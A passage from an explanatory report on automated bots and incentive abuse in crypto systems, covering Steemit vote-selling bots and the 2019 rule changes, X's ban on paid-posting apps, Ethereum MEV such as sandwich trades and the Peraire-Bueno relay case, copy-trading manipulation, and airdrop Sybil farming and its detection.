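The detection method finds the words an account uses most often, measures how far each of the account's texts is from that vocabulary, and groups texts at similar distances. An account that fills in a template produces texts at almost the same distance. Combined with measures from earlier work on Facebook and Twitter, the method classified about 93% of accounts correctly.

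Payment records were much less useful for detecting bots than text and social behaviour. The best program using only blockchain data, such as transfers, had an F1 score of about 72 out of 100, while the best one using text and social behaviour scored 89. The F1 score penalizes both missed bots and false alarms. But of the 39 accounts that had sent money to more than 200 others, 36 were bots.

The test favoured the method, because Kim and colleagues had labelled accounts largely by looking for templates, which is also what the method looks for. They point out that their labels also took account of other signs, such as copied news. The larger problem is that the method depends on bots using templates, as they did in 2019. A program that uses a language model can write every post differently, so it would be much harder to catch this way.

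Bots may not have driven people away from Steemit. *Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform* (Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) examined whether changes in bot activity were followed by changes in human activity. More engagement by bots was associated with more engagement by humans, though the association weakened as a post collected more votes.

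This is evidence against the simple view that bots crowd out people, but it shows little about whether the posts got better. Human voters had a financial reason to vote early on posts that a bot would later support, because those votes earned more. A large purchased vote could also move a post to a prominent place on the site, where more people saw it. Both effects would raise engagement even if the post were worthless. Some of the activity counted as "human" may also have come from automatic voters.

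### The 2019 repair

In May 2019, Steemit conceded in *Improving the Economics of Steem* that the incentives had gone wrong. It cited self-voting, spam, and holders who lent to bid bots instead of looking for good posts. It supported three changes that users had proposed and argued that they would work only if adopted together. The witnesses agreed, and the new rules took effect on 27 August.

The first change split each post's reward equally between its author and its voters. This was meant to make honest voting more profitable and self-voting less so. It also moved money from writers to large holders, and some users suspected that large holders liked it for this reason. A separate part of the same update took 10% of all newly created tokens out of the reward pool to fund development and other projects.

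The second changed how votes translated into money. On Steem's original curve, a post with twice the votes earned more than twice the reward, as Steemit's developer vandeberg explains in *Reward Curve Deep Dive*. That gave large holders more influence for each token they owned. The platform later made rewards strictly proportional to votes. The 2019 curve was a compromise that paid posts with few votes less than their proportional share and became nearly proportional for posts with many.

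Suppose, as a simplified version of the curve, that a post with vote weight *w* is paid as if its weight were *w*²/(*w* + 10). A holder who puts 100 units on one post gets credit for about 91. Spreading them evenly over ten posts gets credit for 5 each, or 50 in total. People who vote for themselves therefore earn more by concentrating their votes on a few posts, where others are more likely to notice the self-voting.

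The new reward curve reduced small authors' earnings. According to Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?*, it would lower payouts for posts that would have earned less than 20 STEEM under the old rules and raise them for posts above that level. A user replied that most posts didn't get near 20 STEEM without a bid bot, so the curve gave authors another reason to buy votes.

The third change let users cast some downvotes without using up the voting power they had for upvotes. A downvote reduces a post's reward. Before the change, it used as much voting power as an upvote and earned nothing. Steemit's *HF21* describes a separate downvote allowance worth 25% of a user's normal voting power, which in practice allowed about two and a half full-strength downvotes a day.

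### Why the first change was not enough

Before the new rules took effect, rycharde calculated how the equal split would affect vote sellers. For a buyer who paid 1 STEEM to still receive 1.05, a bot would have to cast a vote worth 2.10 STEEM instead of 1.40. It was unclear how much of the voters' larger share the bot would capture, so rycharde tried both 15% and 20% of the vote's value.

| | Old split | Equal split, bot captures 15% | Equal split, bot captures 20% |
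|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vote the bot casts (STEEM) | 1.40 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Bot's income (STEEM) | 1.21 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| Income as a share of the vote | 86% | 63% | 68% |
| Author's share from voting for oneself | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Bot's advantage over self-voting | 15% | 26% | 36% |

Returns from selling votes would fall, but returns from self-voting would fall even more, so holders deciding where to put their stake might find bots more attractive by comparison. Rycharde predicted that vote selling would survive with small adjustments, and deliberately left out downvotes, treating them as a social question that arithmetic couldn't settle.

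That omission probably mattered a great deal. The buyer in the example pays 1 and makes a profit of 0.05. If downvoters cancel the reward for a fraction *q* of bought votes, the buyer profits on average only while (1 − *q*) × 1.05 is greater than 1, or *q* is below about 5%. Cancelling the reward for one bought vote in twenty was enough to eliminate the buyer's average profit, far fewer than the nine in ten needed against cheap fake wallets.

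Sellers could respond by cutting their prices, but they would then lose most of their income from buyers. They would still receive the voters' share of the reward, so even a cheap sale was better than voting for nothing. Smartsteem, one of the larger vote sellers, announced in *The Future* that it would rebalance its revenue after the change and admitted that it didn't know how the downvotes would affect buyers' confidence.

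### What happened after August 2019

Downvoting did increase. *Tumbleweed for Sale / DV+Comment+Bid-Bot data*, a user's running count, shows more than 4,000 downvotes on each day from 3 to 6 September, up from 2,345 on 1 September. By mid-October, vote-selling income at nearly all the bid bots had fallen by more than 90%, according to *NewSteem Onslaught Continues as Vote Sellers Capitulate* (2019). Its writer was openly campaigning against the bots, but anyone could check the payments on the blockchain.

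A later academic study, *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), supports the direction of that result. It compared activity before and after 27 August, looking for a sudden change at that date. Upvotes by bots and payments from users to bots both fell significantly, but the amount of voting power that users lent to bots did not change significantly.

So the trade shrank while the bots kept their borrowed voting power. One explanation comes from a user's post, *Why you may be getting downvoted*, which argued that lenders would still earn more from bots than from honest voting because they received part of both the bids and the voters' rewards. If customers stopped coming, the bots would have to use their votes to earn ordinary curation rewards, which the equal split had just doubled. Lenders could therefore leave their stake with the bots and still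 collect an income without reading any posts.

Li and colleagues also found drawbacks. Human users cast fewer upvotes, and the number of posts and comments fell. Pairs of users downvoted each other more often, which suggests that some were retaliating. Li and colleagues think people hesitated to post because they feared negative feedback.

They attribute these effects to the new downvotes, but all three changes took effect at the same time, so comparing before and after can't separate them. Human voting may have fallen because people disliked being downvoted, or because small posts now paid less. The fall in bot payments is easier to connect to downvotes, because rycharde's arithmetic gives little reason to expect it from the equal split alone, but the new curve may also have contributed by pushing bought votes onto fewer, more visible posts.

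Users had retaliated with downvotes before. In *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) studied downvotes from April 2016 to March 2020 and found that on average about 9% were mutual, meaning two users had downvoted each other. Some of those pairs may just have disliked each other's posts. Most users who cast downvotes did so rarely, and 46% of them cast only one. Suspected bots made up about 14% of the heaviest downvoters, though Sun and colleagues identified them by usernames made up of a word and a number, which many people also use.

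In March 2020, seven months after the new rules took effect, a struggle over control of the platform led many users to leave for Hive, a rival copy of the Steem blockchain. Steemit had said in its notice about the rules that its system of elected witnesses left "very little interest in creating sister-forks," as it called such copies. Hive kept many of Steem's features, but the split divided the community and left little time to learn whether the fix would last.

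### Paying for posts on X

A newer group of companies paid people to post on X (formerly Twitter) instead of building their own social network. They called the business *InfoFi*. Kaito, one of the largest, had a product called Yaps that used leaderboards to rank people who posted about cryptocurrency and rewarded them with tokens. Cookie DAO ran a similar product called Snaps. Both relied on X's interface for outside programs.

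On 15 January 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting. He blamed them for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam" in a statement that ForkLog (2026) reproduces in full. X had already cut off the apps' access. Bier expected the site to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore" (The Block, *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies*, 2026).

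Kaito said it would close Yaps and its paid leaderboards, and its token fell by more than 14%, according to Unchained's *X bans incentivized posting apps prompting shakeup in crypto engagement platforms*. Shahid (2026) reports in *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects* that Kaito turned to a marketing service called Kaito Studio and that Cookie ended Snaps. Kaito Studio would sort creators into tiers and extend to YouTube and TikTok, so paying people to promote cryptocurrency continued.

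The scale of the spam is less certain than the ban. Spirkovski reports in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* that automated accounts produced 7.75 million posts about cryptocurrency on 9 January, an increase of 1,224%, which implies a starting level of about 585,000. Spirkovski attributes the increase to InfoFi rewards, but bots are hard to identify reliably, and a spike on a single day could have other causes. It is also unclear how much of the spam came from language models. Bier's phrase "AI slop" suggests that much of it did, and when a model can write a new reply for very little money, almost any reward for posting is worth farming.

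X could act much faster than Steemit because one company controlled access to the posts. Steemit took about three months to go from a proposal to new rules, and it needed the witnesses to agree. X stopped Kaito and its competitors from using its interface, which made it much harder for them to see who had posted what and pay accordingly. X didn't have to decide which of the millions of posts came from bots. The ban also ended payments to people who wrote their own posts, and it gave the companies that depended on X no time to adapt.

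## Trading bots as predators and prey, 2017 to 2026

Steemit's automated voters earned money by guessing where other people's votes would go, whereas trading bots on Ethereum could often read other people's trades before those trades took effect.

A transaction passes from computer to computer across the network and waits in the *mempool*, a public queue, until someone puts it in a block. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. Anyone who runs a computer on the network can read the queue and simulate what each transaction will do. Whoever assembles the block chooses the order of transactions, and usually starts with the ones that pay the highest fees. A bot that sees a profitable trade in the queue can copy it, offer a higher fee and take the profit.

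*Maximal extractable value* (MEV) is the profit available to someone who can add, leave out or reorder the transactions in a block. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea as "miner extractable value" because miners assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time.

### A sandwich trade

Many decentralized exchanges are smart contracts that hold a pool of two tokens. A trader puts one token in and takes the other out. In the simplest design, the contract sets the amounts so that multiplying the two balances always gives the same number.

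Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH (ether) and 200,000 USDC, so the product is 20 million and one ETH costs about 2,000 USDC. If a user spends 20,000 USDC and there are no fees, the pool's USDC rises to 220,000. Its ETH must fall to 20,000,000 / 220,000, or 90.91, so the user gets 9.09 ETH.

Every purchase raises the price for the next buyer. In a *sandwich*, a bot buys just before the user and sells just after:

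| Step | Trader receives | ETH left in pool | USDC left in pool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | | 100.00 | 200,000 |
| Bot spends 10,000 USDC | 4.76 ETH | 95.24 | 210,000 |
| User spends 20,000 USDC | 8.28 ETH | 86.96 | 230,000 |
| Bot sells its 4.76 ETH | 11,941 USDC | 91.72 | 218,059 |

The user gets 8.28 ETH instead of 9.09, about 9% less, and the bot makes about 1,940 USDC. In effect, the bot takes the missing 0.81 ETH from the user and sells it to the pool at about 2,400 USDC per ETH.

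Users can set a limit on how much worse than the quoted price they will accept. With a limit of 1%, this user's trade would fail if it returned less than 9 ETH. The bot could then spend only about 1,055 USDC on its first purchase, and its profit would drop to about 220 USDC. But a tight limit also makes trades fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons, so many users set a looser one.

### Arbitrage and its cost

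Some MEV doesn't harm users. If no bot sandwiches the user in the example, the purchase leaves the pool's price at 2,420 USDC per ETH while the price on other exchanges is still 2,000. An arbitrage bot can buy 9.09 ETH elsewhere for 18,182 USDC and sell it to the pool for 20,000. The bot makes 1,818 USDC, the user keeps all 9.09 ETH, and the pool's price returns to 2,000 for the next buyer. This kind of pool depends on such trades because its contract has no other source for the market price.

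When a token's price moves on other exchanges first, bots can profit at the expense of the people who supplied the pool's tokens. If ETH rises to 2,420 USDC elsewhere, a bot can buy 9.09 ETH from the pool for 20,000 USDC and resell it for 22,000, a profit of 2,000 USDC.

Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, studied arbitrage between Ethereum's decentralized exchanges and ordinary ones such as Binance. They estimate that 19 major traders took in $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025, or about $32 per trade, before paying the firms that put their trades into blocks. Only half of each trade appears on the blockchain, so Wu and colleagues inferred the other half from Binance's prices. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026), which models how prices jump, suggests that the usual rules for spotting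 these trades may miss some of them.

Sandwiching is common too, but the sums are smaller. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, confirmed 117,581 attacks on publicly visible trades in November and December 2024. Many victims traded again the same day, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the attack. Within 60 days of their first attack, about 37% switched to private channels, which send trades directly to the firms that assemble blocks.

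Private channels leak. Mancino and Rezzoli also found 2,932 attacks on private trades, with a median loss of about $27, and a single bot carried out nearly two-thirds of them. They conclude that private routing doesn't guarantee protection. It does seem to help a great deal, though, because their data contain more than twice as many private swaps as public ones and about 39 times fewer confirmed victims among them. (Some of those private swaps were probably bots' own trades, which makes the comparison rough.)

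By March 2026, 95% of the trading volume on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges went through private channels, according to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, an organization that builds software for this market. The post also shows that automated totals of public ledger data can be badly wrong. A popular dashboard put sandwich bots' profits for the previous 30 days at $4.7 million, and three trades in nearly worthless tokens made up 99% of that. In one, a user spent $1.44, but the dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million. Without the three trades, the average profit per attack falls from about $76 to less than $1.

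### What the competition produced

That remaining dollar is small because, by the dashboard's figures, bots paid about $22 per attack in fees and tips. Nearly everything they took from users therefore went to the network and to those who assemble its blocks. The bots' owners didn't want this result, but each paid a little more than the last rival to go first.

Daian and colleagues recorded an early bidding war between trading bots. On 15 November 2018 someone offered to buy an obscure token at about ten times its market price, apparently by mistake. Two bots tried to fill the order, each offering higher transaction fees to get in first. One made 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other 43 in 12.1. The winning bid came after five seconds, at 134 gwei per unit of gas, up from an opening bid of 25. The winner took in about $267 and paid about $5 in gas, while the loser paid about $1.50 for a failed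 transaction.

Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, and the eventual winner's last offer was 7,716 gwei. At that price, the transaction would have cost about 0.87 ETH, more than the 0.79 ETH it brought in. The bot avoided a loss only because the timing of the block let it win with an earlier, lower bid.

Such fights were less common than the example suggests. Daian and colleagues ran modified network computers for nine months and collected 708 million observations of bots' bids. They estimated that the bots' revenue from the simplest risk-free trades was more than $6 million, counting only some exchanges. Most opportunities drew a single bidder, and the median winner kept 65% of the revenue. Bots often kept most of the money even when they had competition. Daian and colleagues attribute this to cooperation without any agreement, since bots that repeatedly bid against each other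 earn more if they raise their bids slowly.

Daian and colleagues ran a test bot on Ethereum that captured 58% of the trades it tried for, until newcomers outcompeted it. They had contributed to this competition themselves by describing the opportunity publicly in August 2017. Most of the profitable bots they later studied appeared soon afterwards.

Since 2022 most Ethereum validators, the computers that propose new blocks, have used a Flashbots program called MEV-Boost to get blocks that specialist *builders* have already assembled. Traders pay builders for a good position in the block, and builders pay validators to propose it. Wu and colleagues found that three builders dominated the market and two of them ran their own arbitrage operations. The number of major arbitrage traders fell from 23 to 11 by early 2025, when the top three handled 90% of the volume.

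Cheaper networks such as Base had a different problem. Users on Base send transactions directly to a single operator instead of a public queue, so bots can't see trades before they execute. Bots instead send a stream of transactions that check for a profitable trade on arrival and do nothing if there isn't one. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that bots on such networks rarely pay extra to go first and prefer to send duplicates.

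The lower the fee, the more attempts bots make at the same opportunity. As with fake wallets claiming shares of a pot, bots add attempts until one more is worth no more than it costs. If an opportunity is worth $1 and each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, bots make about 1,000 attempts, and halving the fee doubles that number.

*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) models this logic and compares the model with what happened on Base. When fees collapsed in March 2024, Base began to raise its capacity, and these speculative transactions absorbed about half of the increase through early 2025. By June 2025 they were using 184 times as much gas as before the fee cut, while all other transactions were using about 11 times as much. Earlier work cited in the paper found that only 6% to 12% of the attempts led to a trade.

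Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, found nearly 1.4 billion transactions on Ethereum, Optimism and Base between September 2023 and July 2025 that changed nothing on the ledger except the fee payment. On Base, such transactions made up 37% of the total, and speculative bots sent 68% of them. The paper also found that most of the speculative arbitrage bots lost money after the cost of failed attempts. Etherscan and other companies that index the blockchain withdrew free access to their Base data because the volume of transactions cost them too much.

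Base tried two ways to reduce spam. In June 2025 it cut its target capacity from 70 million to 50 million gas per block, and over the next month speculative use fell by 34%. But other use fell by 24%, so ordinary users bore much of the cut. Raising the minimum fee targeted bots better, because an extra fraction of a cent per transaction matters little to a person making one trade but adds up for a bot making thousands of attempts. As the minimum rose, daily speculative gas use fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026. Wang and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed. The fall is consistent with their model, but most of the spam remained.

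### Baiting the bots

A sandwich is safe for the bot only if all three trades happen in the planned order. If the bot buys and the victim's purchase never follows, the bot may be stuck with tokens that nobody wants. Builders protect bots by including all three trades together or not at all. A service called a *relay* then holds the block and doesn't show the validator its contents until the validator has signed a summary of it.

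In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, got around this protection. They ran validators and placed eight transactions as bait for sandwich bots. When a block containing the bots' trades reached their validator, it signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers then swapped in their own transactions, and prosecutors alleged that they drained about $25 million in 12 seconds. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives an example from the trial in which a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens.

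Federal prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and several kinds of conspiracy. After a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for three days without agreeing, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, Bloomberg Law reported. In a note quoted by Blockworks, the jurors had written, "Some cried. Many have not slept." On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers and closed the case.

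Wire fraud requires a *material* misrepresentation, a falsehood that could influence the person or system that receives it. Clarke found that the zeroed fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient," because the relay's software never checked them. The bait didn't count as a lie either. Clarke found no misrepresentations in the brothers' transactions and noted that no regulated market's rules prohibited them, according to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

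This reasoning makes it hard to prosecute crude tricks on software as fraud. A program that checks its inputs will reject a plainly false one, and a program that doesn't check them can't be deceived by it. Using a false input good enough to pass a check might still count as fraud.

Prosecutors had also relied on a theory of how an "honest validator" should behave. Toon's *Code is Law* (2026) reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center worried the theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum. Clarke called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use." She compared the case to Avraham Eisenberg's, who exploited the trading platform Mango Markets in 2022. In 2025 a court threw out Eisenberg's wire fraud conviction, also for lack of a material misrepresentation, and overturned two others because prosecutors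 had brought the case in the wrong place (WilmerHale, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, 2025).

The acquittal doesn't make such schemes legal. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, or even whether it broke laws that prosecutors hadn't charged. But a bot's owner still has little practical protection, because the money was gone in 12 seconds and the criminal case took two and a half years to end in acquittal.

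Jaredfromsubway.eth, the best-known sandwich bot, carried out roughly 70% of the sandwich attacks on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025. In June 2026 someone used a slower trap to take about $7.5 million from it without stealing a key or finding a bug in a contract, according to Torpey (2026), in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*.

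The trap relied on *approvals*. A contract can move someone's tokens only after the owner approves it to spend up to some amount. Over several weeks the attacker created 66 fake tokens and trading pools that looked profitable to the bot. To trade there, the bot approved the attacker's contracts to spend its real tokens. At first each trade immediately used up its full approval. Later the attacker arranged trades that left part of the approval unused. When enough unused approval had built up, the attacker's contracts took the bot's USDC, USDT and wrapped ether.

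The bot applied its rules consistently, so the attacker could test them with small, harmless trades before setting the trap. This scheme would have failed if the bot had cancelled every unused approval after each trade.

### Handing a key to a trading bot

Most people who trade with bots don't write their own. Services such as Maestro, Unibot and Banana Gun let customers trade by sending commands in the messaging app Telegram, and held keys to customers' wallets so they could act quickly. In October 2023 attackers took about $500,000 from Maestro's users and, a week later, about $640,000 from Unibot's. In both cases the attackers exploited contracts that users had approved to move their tokens, so they didn't need the keys. In September 2024 thieves took about $3 million from a few Banana Gun users. Maestro repaid its customers, and the other two companies promised to do the same. These services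 charged for trades, so unlike dogetipbot they had income to cover losses.

Giving a trading app a wallet's private key remains risky. In November 2026, $2.15 million worth of a token named after the crypto influencer Ansem (Zion Thomas) was sold from a wallet belonging to him, and the token's price fell by almost 60%. Ansem said he had imported the wallet's private key into an account with the trading app Bullpen, and that he believed someone had broken into that account (Lyon, 2026, *Ansem says multimillion-dollar token dump was caused by hack*). The ledger doesn't show who used the key, so it can't confirm or refute his explanation.

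### Manipulating people who copy trades

Other traders use *copy trading* bots, which watch the wallet of a seemingly successful trader and repeat its trades. The method is popular for *meme coins*, tokens based on internet jokes, which anyone can launch in moments on the site pump.fun.

A copier starts at a disadvantage even if the leader is honest. In the earlier pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, the leader spends 20,000 USDC and gets 9.09 ETH, then the copier spends the same sum and gets only 7.58 ETH. If the leader sells and then the copier sells, the leader makes 3,607 USDC and the copier loses the same amount. The copier can profit only if other people buy in the meantime and push the price up.

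Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, call this disadvantage the "imitation penalty" and describe how manipulators increase it. They looked for four kinds of bot in the records of 6,000 coins:

| Bot | What it does | How Luo and colleagues detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle bot | Buys through several wallets as the coin's creator launches it, hiding how much the creator owns | Someone other than the creator buys in the launch block |
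| Sniper bot | Buys other people's new coins almost immediately | Someone other than the creator buys within the next five blocks, about two seconds |
| Bump bot | Buys and sells equal amounts repeatedly, which keeps the coin on the site's front page | Many matching trades with almost no change in holdings |
| Comment bot | Posts hype such as "Bro moon incoming right now" | A language model flags more than one comment |

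Some creators spread their hidden purchases over many blocks, which makes them much harder to detect. In each case the manipulator plans to sell to the copiers this activity attracts.

Bundle bots appeared in about a quarter of the coins and sniper bots were widespread, but neither made much difference to how high a coin's price rose or how long it took to collapse. Luo and colleagues infer that these bots mainly shift profit from slow buyers to early ones. Coins with bump bots or comment bots rose higher and lasted longer.

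That could mean fake attention works. It could also be because a popular coin collects more comments, and so is more likely to have two that the language model flags. The peak price is also a poor measure of what buyers earned, since most don't sell at the peak.

Luo and colleagues then built a defence from three AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One judges the wallet to copy, one the coin and one the timing, and the system combines their confidence scores. On later trades held back for testing, the wallets it chose earned an average of 14% per coin, and someone copying them would have earned an estimated 3%. A standard statistical method was slightly better at predicting which wallets would make money, but people copying its choices would have lost money on average.

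The 3% estimate depends on the agent that judges the coin, without which copiers would have lost about 6%. It also assumes a single copier who trades immediately after each chosen wallet. If many people ran the same system, they would rush to copy the same wallets, and each would pay more than the last.

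## Farming rewards with many wallets, 2020 to 2025

Trading bots made money at other traders' expense, while other operators made it from new services that were giving tokens away. In an *airdrop*, a project distributes free tokens, usually to wallets that have already used its service. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) cites a figure of $4.56 billion for the tokens that projects gave away in 2023.

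A new exchange has little to offer until people deposit tokens in it, and projects hoped that free tokens would attract those first users. The tokens usually carried votes on how the service would run, and the projects wanted to spread those votes widely. In September 2020 the exchange Uniswap began giving its UNI tokens to about 221,000 addresses. Each address received at least 400 tokens, and at least half received exactly 400. Someone who had used Uniswap from ten addresses therefore got at least 4,000.

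### Turning eligibility rules into a script

Projects often announced their rules only after a *snapshot*, the date on which they stopped counting activity. Farmers guessed the rules from earlier airdrops and started farming before anyone had promised them a reward.

A wallet needed little activity to qualify for the airdrop from Arbitrum, a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum Foundation's *$ARB airdrop eligibility and distribution specifications* lists actions that each earned a wallet one point if completed before 6 February 2023. A wallet needed three points to qualify, which it could earn by moving money onto Arbitrum, making transactions in two different months, and making at least five transactions in all.

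A wallet with three points received 1,250 ARB, and one with twelve or more received the maximum of 10,250. Nine wallets with three points each therefore received 11,250 ARB, more than any single wallet could. Points earned after an upgrade in August 2022 were worth half as much. Wallets also earned points for total transaction value, starting at $10,000, but someone could reach that by sending $1,000 back and forth ten times.

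One operator could run hundreds of wallets in four steps:

1. The operator buys ether on an exchange and spreads it among the wallets. One wallet may fund all the others, sometimes through a smart contract that pays them in a single transaction, or each wallet may pass money to the next in a chain.
2. Software takes each wallet through the likely rules: move money to the network, swap some tokens, wait, come back next month.
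3. When the airdrop opens, every wallet claims its tokens.
4. The wallets send the tokens to an exchange, where the operator sells them, and the operator abandons the wallets.

A chain of wallets needed only a few hundred dollars in total, because the same money could pass through each wallet in turn. As with any Sybil identity, another wallet was worth adding whenever its expected reward exceeded the cost of running it.

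### What Arbitrum got for its tokens

The analytics company Nansen designed Arbitrum's token distribution with the network's developers. About 2.3 million wallets had moved money to Arbitrum. The team excluded roughly 135,000 wallets as Sybils and approved 625,143, according to Nansen's *An on-chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community*.

The security researcher X-explore then reported that 148,595 Sybil addresses were still on the approved list. crypto.news' *Arbitrum airdrop marred by Sybil attacks* gives X-explore's estimate that at least 4,000 groups of Sybils stood to collect more than 253 million ARB, or 21.8% of the airdrop to users. If the filter's count and X-explore's are both right, the filter caught slightly less than half of the Sybils, and farming stayed profitable for anyone whose reward was more than about twice the cost of a wallet. But X-explore couldn't see who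 owned the wallets either, so its count is also an estimate.

Messias and colleagues found that recipients sent about 29% of the ARB to an exchange in their first transfer. Across nine airdrops, the figure ranged from 14% to 66%, though the highest, for the service Lido, comes from only 516 recipients. Honest users also sell free tokens, so quick sales alone don't prove farming.

After the airdrop, the number of active addresses on Arbitrum stayed about 50% above its earlier level, but the average number of transactions per address fell to less than 75% of what it had been. The value of the assets on the network rose by more than half and mostly stayed at that level. Messias and colleagues conclude that the airdrop did little to increase long-term use, partly because two rival networks, Optimism and ZKsync Era, grew about as much without holding an airdrop at the time.

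ZKsync is a poor comparison, though. It hadn't issued a token yet, and many people were probably using it because they expected an airdrop. (Messias and colleagues themselves say that the hope of future rewards draws users, and they did some of the work while at Matter Labs, which developed ZKsync.)

### How investigators find one owner behind many wallets

Arbitrum's developers published their method in *sybil detection*. They first removed exchanges and other shared services from the data, because otherwise everyone who had withdrawn money from the same exchange would look like one person. Then they built two graphs, the first of which linked any two addresses that had sent ether to each other. The second used only the first transfer of ether each wallet received and the last one it sent, because a farmer has to put money into every wallet and eventually take it out.

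An algorithm broke large connected groups into smaller ones with many internal links. The developers then looked for known patterns, such as more than 20 addresses passing funds among themselves. In one case, about 400 wallets with very similar activity had sent money to the same exchange deposit address. Since exchanges normally give each customer their own deposit address, this is strong evidence that the wallets had a single owner.

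Most investigations rely on some mixture of four clues:

| Clue | How farmers adapt | Honest users at risk |
|---|---|---|
| One wallet funded all the others | Fund each wallet from a different exchange address | Friends or staff whose first coins came from the same person |
| Money leaves a wallet and returns to its source | Cash out through several accounts | People who move savings between their own wallets |
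| Wallets take the same steps at matching times, with matching amounts | Randomize amounts, order and waiting times | People who follow the same online tutorial |
| Wallets deal only with each other | Add ordinary trades on popular exchanges | Members of a small game or club |

According to Ling and colleagues, common funding is one of the strongest of these clues in earlier research, though it is much less useful for AI agents. The last clue exposed a farm on ZKsync Era in September 2023. The Defiant's *LayerZero tells sybil farmers to out themselves or face airdrop exclusion* reports that the farm's 21,877 wallets were trading a token with unpublished code among themselves on a private exchange.

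That farm was careless, but ZK Nation's *ZK Token FAQs*, which explains ZKsync's later airdrop, describes professional farms whose wallets never interact, draw money from many exchange addresses and imitate human daily habits. It says most such bots are "completely undetectable." Nansen also admitted that farmers and genuine users could leave identical patterns on the ledger.

Farmers can evade a size threshold by splitting their wallets into smaller groups. If investigators ignore groups of fewer than 20, someone with about 1,000 wallets can run 53 unconnected groups of 19. Each group needs a separate source of money, which is inconvenient but adds little to the cost per wallet.

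Lower thresholds catch more honest people. In 2025, another low-fee network, Linea, asked Nansen to check 1,297,203 wallets that had already passed a "proof of humanity" check. Nansen first flagged 654,443, or about half. Polk explains in *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* that many honest people use several wallets, so the team loosened its criteria and tolerated small farmers. It removed 516,960 of the flagged wallets, typically from groups of around 20 or more, and restored the other 137,483.

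CryptoRank's *Linea updates Sybil list after reviewing appeals, removes 3.5k false positives* reports that Linea restored 3,500 wallets after appeals. That is less than 1% of those removed, but the number of mistakes could be much higher, since some honest owners won't have appealed and others may have been unable to prove their case. In the end, 749,662 addresses qualified. The Block's *Linea airdrop checker goes live* reports that Linea's product lead said the project had eliminated more than 800,000 Sybils. That figure is far higher than Nansen's and may include wallets that failed earlier checks.

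Mistakes can also spread. Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between networks, invited the public to hunt for Sybils, and Arbitrum later disqualified every address the hunt had identified. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) calls this inappropriate because the evidence against some addresses is weak, especially where a person runs the wallets by hand. Research data have a similar problem. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) uses 23,240 Sybil addresses from a Binance airdrop that count as "confirmed" because their owners lost an appeal or never made one. A detection program trained on these addresses would learn to repeat any mistakes in the list.

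### LayerZero's offer to farmers

LayerZero, which carries messages between blockchains, tried to get farmers to identify themselves. It took its snapshot on 1 May 2024. Two days later, Mitch (2024) announced in *Addressing Sybil Activity* that farmers who reported their own wallets within 14 days would keep 15% of their tokens. Those who stayed silent and got caught would receive nothing. After the 14 days, members of the public could report farmers and collect 10% of the tokens those farmers would have received.

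Under LayerZero's offer, a farmer expecting 1,000 tokens could confess and take 150 for certain, or stay silent and receive 1,000 × (1 − *q*) on average, where *q* is the chance of getting caught. Confessing yields more only if *q* is above 85%. By 13 May, farmers had reported up to 100,000 of their own addresses, according to ForkLog. LayerZero's investigators first flagged more than two million addresses, then cut the list to 803,093 to avoid penalizing honest users, crypto.news reported. Self-reported addresses were at most about an eighth of that final total, so most farmers seem to have thought they had a reasonable chance of escaping.

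The public hunt had no penalty for wrong accusations, though each report had to cover at least 20 addresses and explain how they were connected. LayerZero soon had so many reports that it temporarily stopped taking new ones. Its chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, suggested requiring a deposit of about 0.02 ETH per report, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers*. Careless accusations would then cost the accuser money if LayerZero kept the deposit whenever a report failed.

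Farmers can also fake the evidence. *Trusta’s AI and Machine Learning Framework for Robust Sybil Resistance in Airdrops*, a post promoting a detection product, says that accused farmers in earlier hunts threatened to "poison" other people's wallets. Presumably they meant to send money from flagged wallets to honest users, who can't refuse an incoming transfer, so that those users' wallets would seem to belong to the farm.

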